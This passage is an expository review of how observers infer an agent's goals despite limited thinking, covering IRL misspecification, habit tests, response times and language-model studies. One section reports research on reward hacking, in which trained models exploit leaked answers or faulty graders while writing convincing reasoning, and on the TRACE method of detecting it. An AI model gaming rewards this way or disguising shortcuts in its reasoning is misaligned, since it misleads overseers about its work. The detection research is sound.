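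Two experiments compared the model's judgements with people's, each using 16 animated sequences. The first used the gem puzzle and had 18 participants after exclusions, and the second used lettered blocks and had 27. The model's judgements correlated with people's at 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.86 in the second.

In one of the gem sequences, the agent wants the red gem, which is behind two doors. It uses a key on the first door without collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck at the second. Both people and the model inferred that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door. At that point, the Boltzmann observer shifted probability from red to yellow, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key. The observer assumes that the agent knows the consequences of each action, so it treats opening a door that makes the red gem unreachable as evidence that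 the agent doesn't want it. It also treated "paer" as evidence that the agent wanted to spell "reap", which takes fewer moves from there than "pear".

Random noise explained some mistakes well enough. When the agent in the gem puzzle took a few wrong steps and corrected itself, models with only random action errors matched people slightly better than the full model did. The Boltzmann observer also did well on short-sighted plans in the block task, where the agent had to undo only one or two moves. Modeling limited search matters most when a mistake leads an agent far in the wrong direction or can't be undone.

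Alanqary and colleagues chose each model's settings to match the human judgements as closely as possible, which could favour the more flexible model. But the full model also did well under most other settings, so the choice of settings is unlikely to explain its whole advantage. The researchers designed the sequences to contain particular mistakes, so the experiments are good evidence about how people interpret mistakes but weak evidence about how often real agents make them. Participants could infer a goal without knowing what had gone wrong. In the block task, they correctly identified unintended actions only 20% of the time.

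### Applying these methods to language models

Researchers have recently begun to fit models of human planning and choice to language models. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used a model of polite speech. In a typical question, a speaker thinks that a friend's cake deserves one star out of five and must choose what to say about it, with options such as "terrible" and "not amazing". The probability of each remark *u* is

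$$\Pr(u) \propto e^{\alpha\left(\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}\right)}.$$

This is a Boltzmann model of a speaker who wants to inform the listener, make the listener feel good, and appear to strike a particular balance between the two. The weights ω show how much each aim matters, and α has the same role as β above. The number φ is the balance the speaker wants to show, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information.

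The researchers fitted the model to language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with no reasoning, a low reasoning budget and a medium one. Compared with no reasoning, φ was on average 0.23 higher with a low budget and 0.21 higher with a medium one. Because the fitted model has no term for the budget, any effect of reasoning has to appear as a change in what the speaker values. An observer could therefore conclude that reasoning makes these language models care more about being informative, when it might only help them work out what a remark would convey.

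The evidence that the budget caused the change is also limited. For Google and OpenAI, the versions with and without reasoning were different models, so they may have been trained differently. The low and medium budgets used the same model, and φ did not differ significantly between them.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, took the goal as given and investigated how far ahead language models effectively plan. The models played four-in-a-row, a game like noughts and crosses on a 4×9 board. The researchers used another model to list every future move considered in 9,696 pieces of the players' written reasoning. They then compared ways of turning these lists into a choice. In one, the player evaluates the positions at the end of each line it has considered and works backwards to choose a move. In another, it evaluates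 only the position immediately after its own move.

The short-sighted version predicted moves better for every language model. When only one version was right, it was the short-sighted one 1,236 times and the far-sighted one 512 times. The far-sighted version might do badly partly because models don't write down every reply they consider, but an experiment on three of the models also supports the short-sighted version. Deleting all the reasoning about the chosen move, along with the final decision, changed the move in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the sentences about the move itself and its immediate consequences reduced this to 2.5% to 4.5%. Restoring the deeper reasoning as well lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

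Written reasoning is a poor measure of the budget that matters for inferring a goal. An observer who saw a model write out a trap four moves ahead and then walk into it might conclude that it wanted to lose. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that it may have ignored that part of its reasoning. Extra reasoning can still help. At a higher effort setting, GPT-OSS-120B considered more moves and won more games. Across models, considering more alternatives predicted winning, while looking further ahead did not. The study covers only one game, so models may use their deeper reasoning in other tasks.

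### When the observer assumes the wrong planner

All these methods need the observer to know roughly how the agent plans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested what happens when the observer is wrong. Their method identified the goal in 87% of block-stacking problems when it used the correct model of how the agents estimated their distance from the goal. When the agents used a cruder estimate than the model assumed, accuracy fell to 43%. Some of that drop occurred because the agents behaved more erratically, which would make their goals hard for any observer to infer. Some mismatches did no harm, and accuracy in the gem puzzle rose from 73% to 90% when the agents used a better estimate than the model assumed. The method also identified the goals of five human players 79% of the time in the gem puzzle and 73% of the time in block stacking, although nobody knows exactly how people plan.

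The general theory gives less reason for confidence. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider an observer who assumes a planner and infers a reward function that would produce the agent's behaviour under it. They find that a very small error in the assumed planner can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. A good fit to the behaviour doesn't rule out such an error. The social scientist in Gabaix and Laibson's example predicts an agent's choices perfectly but wrongly concludes that the agent is impatient.

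The list of possible goals can also be wrong. An agent that likes novelty, like Sorg's simulated bird, might take the near exit and then the moved one to try something different. The careful observer would still be 83% sure that the agent wanted the far exit, because novelty wasn't on the list.

These problems are probably worse for language models than for people. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the usual assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning as unlikely to hold for agents built from language models. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the aims in their formula come from studies of people and may not be the best ones for describing a language model.

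One alternative is to stop assuming that the agent plans. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses a language model to write short programs that might describe an agent's behaviour, then gives more weight to those that predict its actions. Such a program could capture a habit like "take the first exit you see" without any search or goal. This avoids attributing a goal to a cached response, but a program that fits the agent's past actions may not predict what the agent would do with more time. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that past behaviour only partly determines what an agent will do in new situations, even if the agent is competent and always chooses what it thinks is best.

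The method of Jacob and colleagues can learn the budget from the same actions as the goal because the observer has already chosen the planner and has to learn only how long it runs. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that if the observer must also learn the planner, and it could be anything, preferring the simplest combination of planner and goal isn't enough to find the right one.

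## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from limits

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows exactly what an agent would do in every situation and wants to know its goal. In the notation used earlier, the observer knows every action *a* but neither the goal *R* nor the planner *P*, which here includes any limit on the agent's thinking. They prove that every possible goal fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, because a planner can ignore the goal and always produce the observed behaviour. Watching the agent for longer wouldn't help, since the observer already knows everything it would do.

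The hurried chess player who takes the free pawn illustrates the problem. All of these explanations predict the same move.

| Planner | Goal | Why she takes the pawn |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one move ahead | Win the game | She can't see the trap |
| Plans perfectly | Make exactly the moves she makes | Taking the pawn scores 1 and any other move scores 0 |
| Picks the worst action for its goal | Avoid exactly the moves she makes | Taking the pawn scores −1 and any other move scores 0 |
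| Follows a fixed habit | None | She always makes this move in this position |
| Looks one move ahead and picks the worst move for its goal | Lose the game | Taking the pawn looks like the worst way to lose |

Most people would accept the first explanation and dismiss the rest as contrived. An observer might hope to do the same by using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation.

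### Why simplicity may not find the right goal

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out its planner and goal. If a planner and goal fit the behaviour, running the planner on the goal generates it. One more short instruction, "always do this", turns the behaviour into a habit. The habit is therefore never much more complex than the simplest explanation. If the simplest explanation takes 10,000 bits and the extra instructions take 100, the habit takes at most 10,100. Similar reasoning applies to the perfect planner with a tailored goal and the planner that picks the worst action.

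Simplicity also gives little reason to think the player wants to win rather than lose. Two short instructions reverse both the goal and the planner, and reversing them again restores the original, so neither description can be much longer than the other. This holds if the programming language makes these instructions short, as ordinary ones do.

This proves that the contrived explanations are close to the simplest, but not that the right one is more complex. In the example, the right explanation could be the one that takes 10,000 bits. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is more complex than the contrived ones. They argue that it would have to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes, which can't be determined from behaviour alone. People from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and individuals change their minds. Despite centuries of trying, nobody has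 found a simple way to work out someone's goals from their behaviour. These are plausible reasons to doubt that simplicity is enough. But nobody has found a short program that predicts all of a person's behaviour either, and one might still exist.

People infer one another's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and the mistakes they make, which they could not have learned from behaviour alone. An assistant without such assumptions cannot rule out a large loss by acting cautiously. A theorem by Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever the assistant does, its loss under some possible goal will be at least half the largest possible loss.

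### Patience with a short search, or impatience with a long one

Suppose a patient agent can search only ten steps ahead, while an impatient agent can search as far as it likes but cares only about the next ten steps. At each step *t*, both choose the plan that maximises

$$\sum_{k=0}^{10} r_{t+k},$$

where *r* is the reward at each step. The number 10 is a search limit for the patient agent and part of the goal for the impatient one. The two make the same choices in every environment, so no new set of options can tell them apart. The difference still matters to anyone who wants to help them. Steering the patient agent towards a large payoff 20 steps away would do it a favour, but the impatient agent wouldn't care about that payoff.

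An agent that cares fully about ten steps and not at all about the eleventh has an odd goal. A more ordinary kind of impatience is easier to detect. In the next example, the impatient agent values a payoff 4% less for each step of delay, and the numbers in brackets show how much each agent values the delayed payoff.

| Choice | Patient agent, searches 10 steps | Impatient agent, searches without limit |
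|---|---|---|
| 60 now or 100 after 5 steps | Waits (100) | Waits (82) |
| 60 now or 100 after 20 steps | Takes 60 (0) | Takes 60 (44) |
| 20 now or 100 after 20 steps | Takes 20 (0) | Waits (44) |

An observer who offered only the 60 would think the agents were the same, but offering 20 shows that they differ. Well-chosen tests can therefore reveal a search limit if the observer can rule out odd goals, which requires grounds other than the agents' choices.

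### When the cost of thinking can be anything

Resource-rational models narrow the possible planners by assuming that an agent makes the best use of limited computation. Armstrong and Mindermann think this could help in theory by showing which human biases are sensible ways to save effort. They expect the approach to be extremely difficult in practice, and point out that it assumes people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for.

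Another objection is that such a model can explain anything if the modeller is free to choose the penalty for thinking. In the earlier example, looking at option B before choosing raised the agent's expected payoff by 1.5. The modeller can make the agent appear rational whatever it does, by setting the penalty below 1.5 if it looks and above 1.5 if it doesn't. *The Bayesian boom* describes a similar complaint from 2012, when Bowers and Davis argued that researchers who modelled the mind as an ideal reasoner could adjust the assumed beliefs and utilities until almost any behaviour looked optimal.

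Some freedom in how a model specifies the goal may be hard to avoid. *A resource-rational theory of set size effects in human visual working memory* models how precisely people remember several things at once. The researchers used people's answers to estimate how steeply the penalty rises with the size of a mistake. Three versions with a fixed penalty fitted worse, even after the researchers corrected for the estimated version's extra flexibility. They expect this kind of estimate to be unavoidable, because rewards differ between experiments and people differ in motivation.

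A model whose penalty for looking is a free parameter can still be refuted if the same penalty has to explain many choices. For example, no single penalty makes it rational for an agent to look when looking is worth 1 but not when the same look is worth 3.

Researchers can also measure mental effort separately. *Wagers for work* asked people to rate the fair wage for mental tasks and used the ratings to estimate the effort of particular operations, such as holding more information in memory. It also checked whether the ratings reflected the effort of pressing keys or a wish to avoid errors. A modeller could fix the value for mental effort at such an estimate, then predict how long the same people would think about a different task. If the prediction failed, the modeller couldn't change that value to make it fit. But a wage rating is behaviour too, and someone might ask for more simply because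 they want more money, so the estimate still depends on an assumption about how ratings relate to effort.

### How far a wrong planner can mislead

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take. An observer who assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards might infer that the student loves long nights of writing. An AI system acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

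Some wrong assumptions about an agent's mistakes are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an observer who uses the Boltzmann model and has unlimited data can correctly infer which behaviour would be best for the agent, even if the agent's mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula. It is enough that, in every situation, the agent is most likely to choose the best action and has some chance of choosing each of the others. The hurried chess player doesn't meet this condition, because her most likely move is the mistake.

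A small error about how much an agent discounts the future can do more damage. Suppose an agent gains 950 when it enters a red room and loses 1,000 when it leaves one step later. If it gives each step 0.95 times the weight of the one before, the loss counts as 950 and cancels the gain, so the agent will act as though red rooms had no reward. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even an observer who knows the planner can't rule out rewards that cancel like this, however much behaviour they see.

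The ambiguity is harmless while the observer uses the right weight. If the observer uses 0.96 instead, a gain of 960 and a loss of 1,000 would cancel, so this reward would seem to fit an agent that ignores red rooms. But at the agent's real weight of 0.95, the same reward would make every visit worth 10. If the gain and loss were a thousand times larger, every visit would be worth 10,000, which could outweigh everything the agent cares about.

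In later work, Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. If the observer's discount rate is wrong by any amount, however small, nothing guarantees that the inferred reward will be within any distance below 0.5 of the true one. The theorem has several conditions:

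- The environment has a finite number of situations and actions, and in at least one situation the agent's action affects what happens next.
- Rewards that cancel like those in the red room don't affect behaviour in the observer's model. This is true of both perfect planning and the Boltzmann model when they discount the future at a constant rate.
- The observer allows for every possible reward function.

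Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounting, the pattern that Gabaix and Laibson's agent appears to show.

The theorem describes a worst case, in which a badly wrong reward fits the behaviour perfectly. It does not show that an observer would choose that reward. An observer might avoid the problem by excluding rewards with huge gains and losses that cancel, but only if the agent's real goal does not include any. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that, in experiments, Chan and colleagues found large errors with wrong models of behaviour but smaller errors with more accurate ones.

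### Predicting what an agent will do somewhere new

An observer who mainly wants to predict an agent may still need to know more than its past behaviour. Bellot and colleagues consider an unusually well-informed observer, who knows the agent's goal and knows that it always chooses the action it expects to be best. The agent is right about what its actions do in the setting where the observer has watched it, but the observer doesn't know what the agent believes they would do in other settings.

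In one example, an AI system must choose between treatments X and Y for patients who also take a second drug. That drug fixes everyone's blood pressure at a level that only 40% of earlier patients had. Among that 40%, X worked for everyone and Y worked for half. These results favour X, but the observer doesn't know how the system expects the treatments to work in the other 60% once the drug has changed their blood pressure.

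| Treatment | Known successes, as a share of all patients | Lowest success rate the system could expect | Highest success rate the system could expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Y | 20% | 20% | 80% |

The ranges overlap, so the system could believe that either treatment is better. Bellot and colleagues prove that, when the system knows nothing else about a patient, an observer can rule out a treatment only if its highest possible success rate is below another treatment's lowest. If 90% of the earlier patients had already had the new blood pressure, X's possible success rate would range from 90% to 100% and Y's from 45% to 55%. The observer could then be sure that the system wouldn't choose Y.

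This theorem applies only if the observer knows exactly what will change. If the system learns only that something about blood pressure will change, and the observer doesn't know what either, past behaviour can't rule out any choice.

Limits on an agent's thinking make its behaviour harder to predict. Bellot and colleagues model a limited agent as one that reliably notices a difference between two actions only if the difference is large enough. In the 90% example, X is at least 35 percentage points better than Y, but an observer couldn't rule out the agent choosing Y if it might overlook differences of up to 40 points.

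Uncertainty about the goal adds to the problem. Suppose the system's own definition of health agrees with at least 90% of the successes that doctors record. In the original example, the system could then expect X to be as much as 64 points worse than Y, compared with 40 points when the observer knew its goal. If the observer can't assume any connection between the system's goal and the recorded outcomes, they can't make any prediction.

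### What helps, and what it assumes

Observing an agent in several environments helps if the observer already knows how the agent plans. Cao and colleagues showed that combining behaviour from several environments can reduce the number of rewards that fit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that the inferred reward will carry over to new environments, even if some ambiguity remains, as long as the observed environments differ enough in where actions lead. Using several environments can also narrow the ranges that Bellot and colleagues calculate. But more environments don't help if the planner could be anything, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

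Increasing the computation budget would distinguish a patient agent that can search only ten steps ahead from an impatient agent that cares only about the next ten steps, because only the patient one would use the extra computation to pursue more distant payoffs. The observer has to assume that the agent can use the extra computation and that its goal doesn't change with the budget.

An observer who sees how each agent reaches its decision could tell the same two agents apart on a single budget, if the impatient one examines distant payoffs before dismissing them. The mouse clicks recorded by Callaway and colleagues and the probes on the Sokoban network both give this kind of evidence. It helps only if the observed process drives the choice. Chen and colleagues found that language models' moves in four-in-a-row depended little on the deeper lines in their written reasoning. But even partial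 knowledge of the process can help. Bellot and colleagues show that their ranges narrow if the observer knows, for example, that a measured factor accounts for any hidden link between blood pressure and recovery.

An observer can also assume that the agent plans the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues point out that this isn't enough by itself, because an agent that always pursues its goal looks the same as one that always does the opposite of what its goal requires. The observer must also assume that the agent is close to optimal, or know its goal in some of the tasks. In the second case, the observer can learn how the agent plans from those tasks and use that to infer its goals in the others.

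Shah and colleagues tried both approaches on simulated agents in a grid, using a neural network to learn the planner. The agents' biases included a short planning horizon, which represented limited computation. Learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the network only roughly approximated an exact planner, and the resulting errors were much larger than the benefit, so an exact planner with slightly wrong assumptions did better overall. The study used 2019 networks, and better ones could change the result.

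The assumption of a shared planner may also be too strong. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. An agent's budget can differ between tasks, so an observer who learned the planner from unhurried decisions could misread hurried ones unless they estimated the budget separately, as Jacob and colleagues do.

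## Cutting thinking short as a test of what an agent is doing

An evaluator who controls an agent's budget doesn't have to infer it from behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues gave their Sokoban network extra thinking steps to see what it would do with more time. Reducing thinking time can be just as informative, because it can expose a response that longer thought normally corrects. Psychologists use this method to study habits, and AI researchers use a version of it to detect when language models take shortcuts.

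### Working for something no longer wanted

Psychologists use "habit" to mean a cached response that can persist after the person stops wanting the result. The standard test for one is the *devaluation test*. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat until it is full. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food, so the rat can't learn anything new during the test. A rat that now presses less was working for the food, while one that presses as much as before seems to be acting from habit.

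The test has been harder to use with people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had practised for three days kept pressing a key for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while people who had practised for one day pressed less. Three later studies did not find this effect of practice. In all of them, some people kept pressing, and Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspect that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it right away, so they could have been saving it for later.

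Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that earned real money, then announced that one of the two would lose money instead. Among 107 students, three days of practice produced no more habitual behaviour than one day, and most students adjusted to the change. Those who didn't adjust were more likely to have misunderstood the announcement. In data from two of the earlier studies, people were also more likely to keep pressing if the meal had done less to put them off the snack. An agent that keeps working for an outcome may therefore still want it, or may not have noticed that it lost its value. An evaluator needs to rule out both before calling the behaviour a habit.

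### A habit that appears only under time pressure

People might also form habits that they usually have time to override. Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019 by controlling how long people had to prepare each response. Their 22 participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four symbols, and practised 1,000 times a day for four days. The researchers then swapped the keys assigned to two of the symbols.

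Working at their own pace, participants needed about 44 attempts to master the new arrangement after four days of practice on the old one, compared with about 40 when they had barely practised it. The four days seemed to have left no habit. In the next part, participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth, whether or not they were ready. The symbol appeared between 0 and 1,200 milliseconds before that tone.

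With less than about 300 milliseconds to prepare, people guessed. With 300 to 600 milliseconds, they pressed the old key more often than chance, and with more time they mostly pressed the new one. In the first 300 milliseconds after accurate responses became possible, the old key's share of responses was 25 percentage points higher after four days of practice than after minimal practice. In the next 300 milliseconds, the difference was 7 points.

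Hardwick and colleagues explain this as a race. The old response is ready first, and the new one replaces it if there is time. If *F*<sub>old</sub>(*t*) is the chance that the old response is ready by time *t*, and *F*<sub>new</sub>(*t*) is the chance that the new one is, then

$$\Pr(\text{habitual response at } t) = F_{\text{old}}(t)\,\big[1 - F_{\text{new}}(t)\big].$$

Suppose that after 450 milliseconds the old response is ready 80% of the time and the new one 30% of the time. The person then acts from habit on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of attempts. By 900 milliseconds the figures might be 100% and 95%, so the person acts from habit on only 5% of attempts.

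More practice could raise the old response's figure at 450 milliseconds from 80% to 95%. Habitual responses would then rise to about 67%, even though the habit would be no harder to override. This may have happened in a second group of 14 people, who practised for 20 days. They made more habitual errors under time pressure than the four-day group, and their faster old responses were enough to predict the increase. In *To break a habit, timing's everything*, Courter and Ahmed point out that the experiments leave open how people unlearn a habit.

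Several research groups have since repeated the main result with swapped responses. Time pressure has much less effect in a devaluation test. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, gave two groups of just under 30 people the same six days of training. One group then had to switch responses, and the other had to stop making responses that led to a devalued outcome. Both had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare. In the table, 0 means people adjusted perfectly to the change and 1 means they didn't adjust at all.

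| Test | 0.2 to 0.5 seconds | 1.1 to 1.4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a different response | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Stop responding for an unwanted outcome | 0.38 | 0.32 |

One likely reason for the difference is that doing nothing takes no preparation. Even with the least time, people in the second group correctly held back on about 83% of the relevant attempts. Some of their remaining errors may have come from forgetting, since their score on a test of matching pictures to outcomes had dropped from 93% to 79% by the last day. A short budget is probably better at exposing a cached response when the agent must act and only has to choose how. Kaplan's language models, for example, had to answer, and they gave far more self-interested answers without reasoning than with it.

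### What response times add

Instead of fixing the time, an evaluator can let people answer when they are ready and record how long they take. Psychologists usually interpret these times with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold in favour of one. If one option is worth *v* more than the other and the threshold is *a*, then, in the version that *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses,

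$$\Pr(\text{choose the better option}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av).$$

The first formula is the Boltzmann model with β = 2*a*. The second adds a prediction about time, which the Boltzmann model lacks. With a threshold of 1, the two formulas give these results.

| Difference in value | Chooses the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 50% | 1.00 |
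| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | Over 99.99% | 0.17 |

Near-ties take longest because the evidence barely favours either option. Choices alone hardly distinguish a difference of 3 from a difference of 6, since the person nearly always picks the same option in both cases. But the response time at 6 is half that at 3, so an observer who also measures response time can better tell them apart.

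*Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) showed how much a single response time can add to what a choice reveals about a person's preferences. In one experiment, 61 people were offered an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50, and 44 turned it down. Their choice alone doesn't distinguish between those 44, but the ones who took longer to refuse tended to be less averse to losses, judging by all 30 of their choices in the experiment (a rank correlation of 0.43). In a related experiment that repeated each choice, people took a median of 2.36 seconds over choices they later reversed, compared with 1.4 seconds over choices they later made again.

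Response times could also help when people disagree. Suppose three people each prefer answer X by 1 unit and a fourth prefers answer Y by 6. X wins the vote, although Y has the higher total value. The fourth person's quick reply is a clue that their preference is stronger. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using such clues when training language models on the judgements of people with different preferences.

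A choice can be slow for reasons other than a near-tie. In the model, a cautious person with a threshold of 2 takes as long to choose between options that differ by 3 as a less cautious person with a threshold of 1 takes when the options differ by about 1.3. People also slow down when options are complicated. Konovalov and Krajbich mostly studied decisions that took one to three seconds, and they warn that a long response time in slower decisions may be a sign of careful thought. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes response times as a noisy measure of how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

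Reasoning length is an even less reliable guide, because a language model can keep writing long after it could have answered, whereas a person in the drift-diffusion model answers as soon as the evidence is sufficient. An evaluator has to interrupt the language model to find out when it could have answered.

### How TRACE detects shortcuts

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward through a loophole without doing the intended task. A model that does this may still write reasoning that looks like an honest solution. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, reason that a loophole is usually easier than the task, so a model that uses one should be able to earn its reward early in its reasoning. Their method, TRACE, works as follows:

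1. The model writes its full reasoning for a problem.
2. The evaluator cuts the reasoning off at several points, each a percentage of its full length.
3. At each point, the evaluator closes the reasoning and makes the model answer immediately. For mathematics, it samples five answers and averages their rewards. For programming, it takes one answer and uses the share of tests passed, or full reward if the answer exploits a loophole in the scoring.
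4. The evaluator plots the reward against the share of the reasoning used. The area under this curve is the TRACE score.
5. If the score is higher than the average for the same model before its reinforcement training, the evaluator flags the answer as a shortcut.

The numbers below are invented to show the calculation.

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
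| Copies a leaked answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Works the answer out | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Finds the problem easy | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one set of mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the scoring program accepted any negative number. For programming, either the prompt contained a solution or the scoring program accepted any code that included the word "else". Training continued until each model earned more reward than one trained without the loophole.

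The researchers then checked which answers depended on the loophole. Where the prompt gave the answer away, they substituted a wrong one and checked whether the model failed. Where the scoring was faulty, they rescored the answers with a correct program. They compared TRACE with a larger language model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating. The table shows F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if a method catches most shortcuts and raises few false alarms.

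| Test on a model with 3 billion parameters | TRACE | Model reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, answer leaked throughout training | Nearly 1.0 | About 0.7 |
| Programming, solution leaked throughout training | About 0.6 | Below 0.1 |
| Mathematics, loophole in only part of the training data | Above 0.8 | Lower |

The reader struggled because the written reasoning was often convincing. One model, asked to count certain triangles in a cube, first derived a wrong number, then appeared to correct itself and arrived at the leaked answer. When the researchers cut its reasoning off early, it already gave the leaked answer. With the faulty scoring program, models wrote ordinary solutions and put a minus sign in front of the result. The length of the reasoning didn't reveal cheating either, because it changed in much the same way during training whether or not the model was learning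 to cheat.

TRACE also helped find a loophole without needing a description of it in advance. The researchers divided answers into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model how the problems in the two groups differed. The model correctly pointed to the ID numbers.

### When an early answer isn't a shortcut

The third row of the invented example has almost the same score as the first, but there the problem is just easy for the model. Training makes models more skilled as well as better at cheating, so a rising score could reflect either. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the scores of models trained without loopholes stayed low, which suggests that skill wasn't the main cause there. But they also found that models relied less on their reasoning when trained on multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, probably because they could guess. A model that keeps writing after it could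 have answered will also score higher. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring that effect on problems known to have no loophole.

The assumption that loopholes are easy to exploit can also fail. When the researchers disguised the leaked answer as a sum, such as 3×3+3 for 12, models took longer to learn to use it but eventually did. A loophole that takes several steps to exploit should produce a lower TRACE score. It is also more likely to show up in the written reasoning, where the larger language model did catch it, so the two methods partly cover each other's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues expect penalising high scores during training to backfire, because models would learn to delay using the shortcut until the end of their reasoning.

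Even a correct detection is weak evidence about the model's goal. A model that pursues reward and looks for ways to get it would score highly, but so would one that has learned to copy any number labelled as an ID. Changing the loophole, for example by moving the answer from the ID number to a file name, could help distinguish them. The reward-seeking model would have a reason to look for the answer in its new place, while the other would go on copying the ID.

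### How forcing an answer can change it

Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) show in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* that how an evaluator interrupts a model can matter as much as when. They gave six small open models an auction task in which the winner pays what it bid. Each model saw five or seven possible bids, with the chance of winning for each, and had to pick the one with the highest average profit. For example, if an item is worth $100 to the bidder, a $60 bid with a 50% chance of winning earns $20 on average, while a $90 bid with a 95% chance earns $9.50.

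The researchers made the models reason for a fixed number of tokens, up to 768, and then asked for an answer. In one version they asked while the reasoning was still open, and in the other they first inserted the marker that ends it. They also let five of the models stop reasoning on their own, within a limit of 4,096 tokens. The table shows how those five did on auctions based on eBay prices. A model scores 0% if it does no better than it did without reasoning, and 100% if it does as well as an exact calculator.

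| Model | 768 tokens, reasoning left open | 768 tokens, reasoning closed first | Stops by itself within 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 42% | 84% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 77% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72% | 86% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 85% | 91% | 99% |

Phi-4-mini's reasoning usually reached the right bid. When the reasoning named a choice, that choice was the best one 94% of the time, but the answer given with the reasoning still open was best only 55% of the time. Closing the reasoning before asking for an answer doubled the score. TRACE does this too, so it avoids this error, but stopping a model mid-calculation can still produce an answer it wouldn't otherwise give.

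The token limit also made some models look as though they had a different goal. When the DeepSeek model and the three Qwen models chose wrongly at 768 tokens, they picked the highest bid 40% to 48% of the time, compared with about 18% if they had picked a wrong bid at random. An observer might conclude that they cared more about winning the auction than about profit. In one case, Qwen3-4B had already calculated that the best bid was the most profitable so far, but it ran out of tokens while checking another and chose the highest bid. When allowed to finish, it chose the best one. With enough tokens, all four models made almost as much profit as the calculator, so the limit explains most of their apparent preference for winning.

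An evaluator who tested only budgets up to 256 tokens might also wrongly conclude that more reasoning made no difference. At those budgets, reasoning barely improved the bids because the models hadn't finished comparing the options. Asking Qwen3-8B to end by listing every option's profit lowered its score at 768 tokens by 22 points, mainly because the longer list no longer fitted in the budget.

### A test with randomly assigned budgets

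These studies suggest how to test whether a limit is hiding an agent's goal. In the auction, for example, a model that keeps choosing the highest bid might be aiming for profit but have too few tokens to work out which bid earns it, might be aiming to win, or might be repeating a cached response of picking the largest number.

The evaluator would begin with two matched problems that need the same calculations but have different answers: the highest bid is the most profitable in one, and a lower bid is the most profitable in the other. A third version could reverse the rules so that the lowest bid is the most likely to win, as when companies compete for a contract. A model whose goal is to win should then switch to the lowest bid, while one with the cached response should stay with the highest. A fourth version, modeled on the devaluation test, could tell the model that its client no longer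 wants the item and add an option not to bid. The evaluator should also ask the model what the client wants, since a model that missed the change could seem to be acting from habit.

For each attempt, a computer would randomly assign a reasoning budget, ranging from none to enough for the model to stop by itself. The evaluator should keep the prompt the same and enforce the budget by cutting off the reasoning, so that the model doesn't react to a stated deadline. Asking for some answers in a second way would show whether the method of interruption affects the results.

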